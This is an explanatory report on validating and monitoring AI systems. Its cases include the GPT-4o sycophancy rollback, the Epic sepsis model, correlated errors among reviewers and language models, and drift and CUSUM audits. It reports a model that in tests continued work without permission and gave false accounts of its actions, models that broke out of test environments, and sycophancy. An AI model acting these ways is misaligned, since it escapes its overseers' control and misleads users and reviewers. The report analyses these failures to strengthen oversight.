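| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy as something to test, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style |
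| A/B test, comparing versions with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version | The measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave positive signals from users more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts.

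The A/B test deserved less weight than it received. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on those ratings. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, even if its answers are poor. Breck and colleagues recommend running a small A/B test on a deliberately worsened model to see whether the measures fall, which might have exposed this problem. If a slightly more flattering model had scored higher, OpenAI would have known that its measures could not detect the flaw.

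Experts' doubts should not always stop a release. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But a vague doubt can lead to a precise test. OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for examples, written a hundred prompts that each contained a bad plan or false belief, and counted how often each version of the model agreed with the plan or belief.

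The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a great many people to the model.

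OpenAI committed itself to several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, including deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and unreliability, can block a release even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative.
- Evaluations for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some versions go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
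- OpenAI announces even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The first account also included a promise to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This addresses the cause more directly than an extra test, but long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, so it is harder to use when deciding on next week's release.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, offers a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it when researchers at the University of Michigan's health system tested it independently in 2021.

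Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one random hospital stay with sepsis and one without. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the higher score to the one with sepsis, so guessing gets 50% and perfect ranking gets 100%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic's own figure was 76% to 83%, and that the researchers found 63%. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* took this to mean that the model identifies 63% of the people at risk, but the real share depends on how high a score must be to trigger an alert. At the threshold the researchers used, it was 33%:

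| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for such a rare condition. The model was right for about 80% of stays, while a program that never gave an alert would have been right for about 93%.

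The two sets of results differed partly because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had in effect built a model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. He thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. Epic's developers could have repeated their own validation many times without finding this fault, because they would have used the same definition each time.

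Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic also told TechTarget that its customers can see the full formula and inputs.

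The complaint about the threshold is weak because the threshold was within Epic's recommended range and the AUC does not depend on it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above the existing 67%. The 183 patients matter more, since a missed case can be fatal, but staff would have had to follow up about 38 stays with alerts for each of them. The point about local tuning was reasonable, and later results give it some support.

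In 2024 another Michigan team asked how much of the model's performance came from information that doctors already had. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, the model was right 87% of the time when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Alerts that come after a doctor has ordered the test are of little use. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, which would make this another case of shortcut learning.

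Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 47% to 83% in outside studies. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse results at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

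Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of model that each hospital can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table shows the model's results when the alert threshold at each site was low enough to catch 60% of cases.

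| Health system | AUC | Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Alerted visits with sepsis | Sepsis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The first version had AUCs of 65% to 84% across the sites, and the second did better at every one. The second also kept most of its advantage when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But most alerts were still false. Even at MetroHealth, which had the highest AUC, four-fifths of alerts were false, largely because sepsis was rare there. A hospital that copied another's threshold could also catch far more or far fewer cases than it expected.

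These results probably overstate the model's performance slightly. The study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the scores for them. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model was also already in use, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect from alerts less likely. The study doesn't show how the model performs without tuning, because all four health systems had tuned it. It also doesn't show whether the model saves lives.

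Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. It scored patients for almost six months while clinicians saw none of the scores (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 94%, 89% or 85%, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

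The overall figures didn't show how much the model's performance differed between groups. On the definition that gave 89% overall, the AUC was 92% for people who went home from the emergency department but only 75% for those admitted from it. The first group made up 68% of all visits, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can get a good overall score largely by distinguishing people well enough to go home from those who are seriously ill, which doctors can usually do without help.

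Independent validation is an assessment by people who did not build the system and can stop or change its release. The 2021 study met only the first condition, because its researchers had no power over the hundreds of hospitals that had already adopted the model. As of August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham came before any clinical use, when the hospitals could still decline the model. The insurer should give its own validators the same power, as bank regulators have long expected banks to do for their models, and let them define a correct decision themselves.

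### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for longer tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and sometimes gave a false account of its actions.

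Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The two results may be connected, because an agent that keeps trying after the obvious route fails has more chances to do something nobody authorised. An average across all the tests could have hidden the worse safety results, as an average hid the insurer's thefts.

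The decision is consistent with OpenAI's commitment after the GPT-4o update to let deception and unreliability block a release. The press reports do not name the two evaluations or give the scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after several of its models broke out of their test environments that summer, and it may have applied a stricter standard than it would have a year earlier.

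## What several levels of review catch, and what they all miss

Each extra level of review costs time and money, and its value depends on whether it catches faults that the other levels miss. Suppose the insurer's 100 wrong decisions go through three checks, one after another, and each check misses 20% of the errors. If the checks are independent, an error that got past one check is no harder for the next one to catch, and the number left is

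100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Now suppose 10 of the 100 errors are invisible to every check, perhaps because all three rely on the same wrong record. Each check on its own still misses 20 errors, so it looks as good as before. Ten of those 20 are the invisible ones, so the check misses 10 of the 90 visible errors, or one in nine. After three checks the number left is

10 + 90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1.

| Number of checks | Errors left if the checks are independent | Errors left if 10 are invisible to all |
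|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 10.01 |

More generally, if a share b of the errors is invisible to every check and each check misses a share m of all errors, then each check misses (m − b) ÷ (1 − b) of the visible ones. After k checks, the share of errors left is b + (1 − b) × [(m − b) ÷ (1 − b)]ᵏ, which never falls below b. The first row of the table is the same in both columns, so the insurer can't find out which column applies by testing each check separately.

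When several components or checks fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures also limit the reliability of systems in which several AI agents answer the same question and a program, the voter, takes the majority answer. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that extra agents can't reduce the system's failure rate below the voter's, and that a shared failure makes all the agents fail at once. Suppose each agent fails on 5% of cases, including 1% on which all of them fail together, and the voter fails on 0.5%. Three agents bring the system's failure rate down to about 2%, but even a hundred could not bring it below about 1.5%.

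### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two reviewers who work separately can use capture-recapture to estimate how many faults neither of them found. Biologists use this method to count fish by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose one reviewer of the insurer's data finds 30 faults and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the faults, her 24 are 60% of the total, which is therefore

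30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40.

Together they know of 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 faults, so about 4 remain.

This calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find a fault the first one missed as a fault the first one found. If there are 10 more faults that neither reviewer could have seen, the real total is 50 and 14 remain, but the three counts are the same, so the estimate is still 4.

The estimate of total faults can be too low even if both reviewers are able to see every fault. Suppose there are 20 easy faults and 40 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each easy fault and a 30% chance of finding each hard one. On average each reviewer finds 30 faults, and about 20 of these, mostly easy ones, are found by both. The estimated total is then about 45. Together the reviewers have found about 40, so the estimate implies that about 5 remain, when the actual number is about 20.

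If the reviewers look for different things, the estimate will be too high instead. For example, one who reads the code and one who reads customers' complaints will find few of the same faults. When two reviewers are similar, the insurer should treat the estimate as a minimum. It has good reason to keep looking if the estimate is high, and an estimate as low as 4 is not enough reason to stop.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

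In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, with the aim that the versions will fail independently, and the versions vote on each output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs do fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million simulated cases.

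Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, sometimes in programs from different universities. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

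Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had used students, imposed no development standards and tested the programs too little. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* replied that the programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. It also said the critics had counted identical faults, which does not show whether programs fail on the same cases. Many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 more programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

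The reply seems convincing on independence, but it does not show that voting is useless, which Knight and Leveson never claimed. Their groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, roughly a seventeenth of the average rate for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. The assumption of independence is even harder to defend for life-critical software, because no experiment can confirm it at the very low failure rates it requires, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

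*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The researchers used the original specification and kept 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

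Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but the benefit was uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no observed failures. The other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program did, so voting gave them no benefit on average.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies is a common way to seek independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how independent those opinions are by comparing 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing would have produced a match only a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often,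 but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second opinion may therefore become less independent as models improve.

Comparing models' answers cannot reveal a mistake they all make. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four language models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. These shared errors occurred on 5.7% of the questions and make up a larger share of each model's errors, so the figure of 10% for invisible errors in the insurer's example is plausible. A few of the 172 may be mistakes in the reference answers.

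Two copies of one model are an extreme case. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, gave pairs of agents 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent passed its work to the other, and ordinary code scored both. When both agents ran the same small model from Mistral, the results were:

| | Share of tasks |
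|---|---|
| First agent failed | 39.4% |
| Second agent failed | 37.2% |
| Both failed, expected if independent | 14.6% |
| Both failed, observed | 36.3% |

Both agents failed on 2,177 of the 2,418 tasks (90%) where at least one failed. The second agent failed on 92% of the tasks that the first had failed, partly because a bad result from the first agent can spoil the second agent's work. But in another part of the study, copies that worked separately still both failed on about 83% of the tasks where either failed.

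Using a different model for the second agent helped a little, but a Google model still failed on 87% of the first agent's failures. Choosing the second model from a different company had no consistent further effect. The main results come from small models that failed more than a third of the time, so the percentages may not apply to stronger ones. In a smaller trial with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, failures were much rarer but still tended to occur together.

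Whether two models make the same mistakes can also depend on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. On a different set of 62 tasks, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model, although a group of other leading models averaged 0.90. The insurer therefore can't tell from the company names whether two models will make different mistakes on claims. It has to test both models on claims whose right answers it knows, and test them again whenever either one changes.

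Mixing models may still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of AI-written code in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The gain depended much more on the choice of models than on the programming language or the prompts.

### AI systems as reviewers

A reviewer's quality depends on its detection rate, which is the share of real faults it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items it flags by mistake. A program that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but is useless because it also flags every sound item.

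Few good measurements of both rates exist for AI code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. Anthropic tested its own reviewer on a single fault, the Claude Code bug, and that test gives neither rate.

For data, both rates can be calculated from the ImageNet audit by Northcutt and colleagues. If the experts' judgments are applied to the whole set, the automated method flagged about 24% of the wrong labels and 8% of the correct ones. The detection rate is low partly because the experts also counted a label as wrong if another label fitted the picture equally well.

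There is more evidence on AI models that judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six leading models on choosing the better of two answers. On average, each judge was right 89% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, but only 68% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of human judgments about how helpful and safe answers are. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because the judges always compared two answers, these accuracy figures do not show how often a judge would notice a fault in a single answer.

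Adding more judges helped less than their number suggests, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench. If n judges have equally variable errors and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variation in the error as much as averaging this many independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9.

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so any number of judges with this correlation is worth at most about 2.3 independent ones. The errors of leading judges were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as within a single company (0.40). But the correlation between a leading judge and one built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, was only 0.07. The open-weight judges were less accurate on RewardBench, so adding one gives a more independent but less reliable opinion.

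Running the same checker repeatedly also produces correlated mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured an automatic checker's mistakes on eight answers to the same question. The correlation between mistakes was 0.53, so the eight verdicts gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Shared errors also distort scores. When a judge and the model it assesses choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is incorrect. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that every AI checker tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even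 though it was not told which model had written them. If the insurer checks a model's claim decisions with a second copy of the same model, the copy is likely to approve many of the mistakes.

### What happens to human review

People can catch faults that models share, but only if they have time to look. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. He and colleagues followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting.

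| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

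The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people were doing more careful review than before, but far too little to keep up with the growth in pull requests.

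The researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature soon after an AI-written change. These are weak tests, as the researchers acknowledge, because they can miss incidents, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. Much of the lost human review may have been catching little, but there isn't enough data to tell.

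Other evidence suggests that the company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. They also wrote fewer comments per line on both kinds of change than they used to. Some companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM instructing its agents that people must not review code.

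Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, can also limit review. Pan and colleagues list it among the human conditions that affect whether anyone detects a technical failure. It may help explain why doctors corrected so little of the bias in the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, though the doctors may have had other reasons for their choices.

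The insurer could measure the effect by hiding the model's decision from staff on a random sample of claims. Suppose staff disagree with the model on 8% of those claims, but on only 2% of similar claims where they see its decision first. Seeing the decision would then have prevented three-quarters of the disagreements. Staff may have been wrong in some of those disagreements, so the insurer would need to recheck the claims to find out how many of the model's errors staff had let through.

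Adding an AI reviewer can make the result worse. Suppose a person working alone misses 20% of faults, and the insurer adds an AI reviewer that misses 30%. If they err independently and the person stays just as careful, 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of faults get through. But if the person starts to trust the AI reviewer and misses 70%, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% get through, slightly more than the person missed alone. The insurer therefore needs to measure how its staff perform with the AI reviewer in place.

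### Which differences between reviewers matter

The value of a proposed check depends on how many of the faults missed by all the existing checks it would catch. Suppose the insurer has about 10 wrong decisions left after three checks. A new AI reviewer might catch 80% of all errors but only 5% of those 10, or 0.5 on average, because it works much like the earlier checks. Phoning customers might catch only 20% of all errors but half of those 10, or 5.

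One way to estimate these figures is to plant known errors among real claims and record which checks catch each one. The estimates will be optimistic, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

A different university or a different company did not guarantee different mistakes in the experiments above. Other differences are more promising:

| Difference | Two checks that add little to each other | A check that adds more |
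|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two assessors read the same claim file | An assessor telephones the customer |
| Method | Two models judge whether a payment looks right | A program recalculates the payment from the policy |
| Incentives | Two managers whose bonuses depend on the release date | An auditor whose pay does not depend on it |
| Authority | Two advisers whom the release manager can overrule | A validator who can block the release |

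The evidence reviewers see probably matters most. If a file wrongly says that a customer cancelled her policy, ten careful people can read it and all refuse her claim. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about chains of AI agents, where a stage that adds no new information only reprocesses what the others had and may lose details. They recommend passing on the source material and keeping judgments separate until they are combined. The insurer's second reviewer should therefore see the original claim, not just the first reviewer's summary.

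A different method helps when the evidence is sound but hard to interpret. A program that recalculates payments isn't affected by a fluent explanation, but it can still make the same mistake as a model if both were built on the same misreading of the policy.

Incentives affect what reviewers look for and whether they report what they find. A manager who loses a bonus when a release is late has a reason to call a worrying result a fluke. An outside auditor can have a similar conflict if the insurer chooses the auditor and can decline to renew the contract.

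How many faults a review stops depends on the reviewers' authority as well as on what they notice. If a reviewer notices 80% of serious faults but the release manager overrules three out of four warnings, the review stops only 20% of those faults. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but they could not block it.

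## Monitoring the system after release

Reviews before release can't cover what customers will send next year, so the insurer also has to monitor the system while it is in use. Some failures, such as a crashed server, are obvious within seconds, but a wrongful refusal may go unnoticed until the customer wins an appeal months later.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it could reveal at the insurer | What it could miss |
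|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Seconds to minutes | The payment system has stopped responding | Wrong decisions that arrive promptly |
| Inputs | As each claim comes in | Half of one broker's forms lack a date | A new policy rule that changes the right answer |
| Outputs | As the system decides each claim | Refusals have risen from 10% to 20% | Extra wrong refusals that extra wrong payments balance out |
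| Corrections by staff and customers | Days to weeks | Staff keep reversing decisions on thefts | Overpayments, which nobody disputes |
| True outcomes | Weeks to months, or never | An appeal shows that a refusal was wrong | Anything that went wrong recently |

Direct evidence of how well a system is working takes longer to arrive than indirect evidence. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives typical delays for four systems in use at one health-care organisation. It took 1 to 3 days to learn whether a patient had needed intensive care, 3 to 14 days to confirm sepsis, and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm a diagnosis in outpatient clinics. The recorded outcome may still be wrong. For example, Wong and colleagues identified sepsis by standard criteria, which don't always agree with a doctor's review of the case.

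Corrections come sooner, but only if someone checks the AI's output. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by several professional societies, suggests using agreement with the radiologist's final report as a stand-in for accuracy. This works less well if the radiologist sees the AI's answer first and tends to accept it, and it doesn't work at all for tools that report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists monitor those tools by reading a random selection of the X-rays the AI classified as normal. An insurer can have staff recheck a random sample of claims in the same way, which gives it an error rate within weeks.

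### What practitioners find difficult

There is little agreement yet on how to monitor AI systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST published as AI 800-4, collected the views of people who do this work. They held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten US federal agencies, and they reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring:

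| Category | What it measures | An example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The error rate in audited claims |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Response times and failed payments |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality output | Whether customers understand why they were refused |
| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Attempts to trick the system with hidden instructions |
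| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Whether each refusal gives the reasons the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups have stopped claiming |

The most basic complaint was a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another said it was unclear what to do once an anomaly appeared. Participants mostly wanted to know how to measure functionality, but for compliance they wanted to know what to measure. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, which could mean that researchers have neglected them.

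Participants also described a shortage of information. A company that builds a model often doesn't know how its customers use it, and the customers can't see inside the model. Databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. More detailed records would help, but they can expose users' private information. Other obstacles were cost, competitive pressure, a shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of expanding human checks as fast as the systems grow. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, also lists detecting drift as a barrier and how often to monitor as an open question.

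The work records what specialists find hard but doesn't test any method. A count of remarks shows what people talked about, not which problems do the most damage. Arithmetic gives at least part of an answer to some of the open questions, including how much to check and how often.

### Comparing inputs with a baseline

A drift statistic measures how far recent inputs differ from those of a baseline period. A common one is the population stability index (PSI). It sorts cases into groups, compares each group's share of the live cases with its share in the baseline, and adds up the results:

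PSI = Σ (live share − baseline share) × ln(live share ÷ baseline share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose 50% of the insurer's claims used to arrive by post, 30% by email and 20% online, and this month the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

- Post: (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 0.022
- Email: (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.3) = 0
- Online: (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 0.041

The total PSI is about 0.063. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is a minor change and one above 0.25 is major. But PSI doesn't measure whether decisions are right, so it can miss harmful changes or flag harmless ones.

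The insurer's model makes all its errors on flood claims, so if floods rise from 4% to 8% of claims, its error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The PSI, calculated from the shares of flood and other claims, is only 0.029, well inside the "minor" range. A change in what the policies cover, such as the one for dropped phones, can double the error rate while the PSI stays at zero.

Now suppose the insurer advertises its website, and the shares for post, email and online become 20%, 30% and 50%. The PSI jumps to 0.55. This triggers a major alarm, but the alarm is false if the model handles online claims as well as posted ones.

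Chance causes false alarms too. With ten equal groups and only 100 live claims, the PSI averages almost 0.1 even when nothing has changed. If a group has no live claims, the PSI can't be calculated, because zero has no logarithm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection depended heavily on the number of cases, and that monitoring a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its inputs. The insurer therefore needs to monitor both inputs and performance, and should treat a high PSI as a reason to look at some claims, not as proof of a fault.

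### How long an audit takes to notice

Auditing a random sample measures errors directly, but a small sample notices a change slowly. Suppose the insurer's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, and staff recheck 200 claims a month. At the normal rate they find two errors on average, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 1.41.

A common rule raises an alarm when the error count is more than three standard deviations above its normal average. Here the limit is 2 + 3 × 1.41 ≈ 6.2, so seven errors raise an alarm. At the new rate, staff find four errors a month on average, and the chance of finding seven or more is only 10.9% a month. The average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.109, or about nine months, during which the system makes about 900 extra wrong decisions. The chance that the audit raises no alarm within a year is 25%.

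When staff check 2,000 claims a month, they normally find an average of 20 errors, with a standard deviation of 4.45 and a limit of 33.3. After the change, the average rises to 40, and the chance of finding 34 or more errors in the first month, which would exceed the limit, is about 85%. But if each check takes 15 minutes, this larger audit takes 500 hours a month instead of 50.

These figures assume that staff choose claims at random and recognise every error, that errors occur independently, and that the insurer knows its normal error rate. They also assume that the rate jumps to 2% at the start of a month and stays there. A slow rise would take longer to notice, and so would errors that staff tend to miss.

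### Adding up weak evidence

The three-standard-deviation rule treats each month separately, so it learns nothing from five errors in March followed by five in April. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries the evidence forward. For the audit of 200 claims it could work as follows:

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. Each month, add the number of errors found and subtract 3, which is halfway between the two errors expected normally and the four expected if the rate doubles.
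3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero. Otherwise a long run of good months would build up credit that could hide a later problem.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 6.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives the general formula:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ₀ − δ)

Sₜ is the total after month t, Zₜ is that month's count, μ₀ is the normal average (here 2) and δ is an allowance for ordinary variation (here 1). In this invented example, the error rate doubles after month 3:

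| Month | Errors found | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | +1 | 6, alarm |

No single month came near seven errors, so the simpler rule would have stayed silent throughout.

A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. The next table compares the rules under the same assumptions as before, with each CUSUM total at zero when the rate rises.

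| Rule | Average time to a false alarm at 1% | Average time to an alarm at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 claims, seven errors in a month | 19 years | 9.2 months |
| 200 claims, CUSUM reaching 6 | 36 years | 6.2 months |
| 200 claims, CUSUM reaching 4 | 7 years | 4.2 months |
| 2,000 claims, 34 errors in a month | 33 years | 1.2 months |

With a threshold of 6, CUSUM is faster than the monthly rule and gives fewer false alarms, without extra auditing. It still can't match an audit ten times the size. The false-alarm figures are for a single chart. If an insurer ran 50 charts, one for each kind of claim, and set each threshold to give a false alarm every 36 years on average, it would get one about every nine months.

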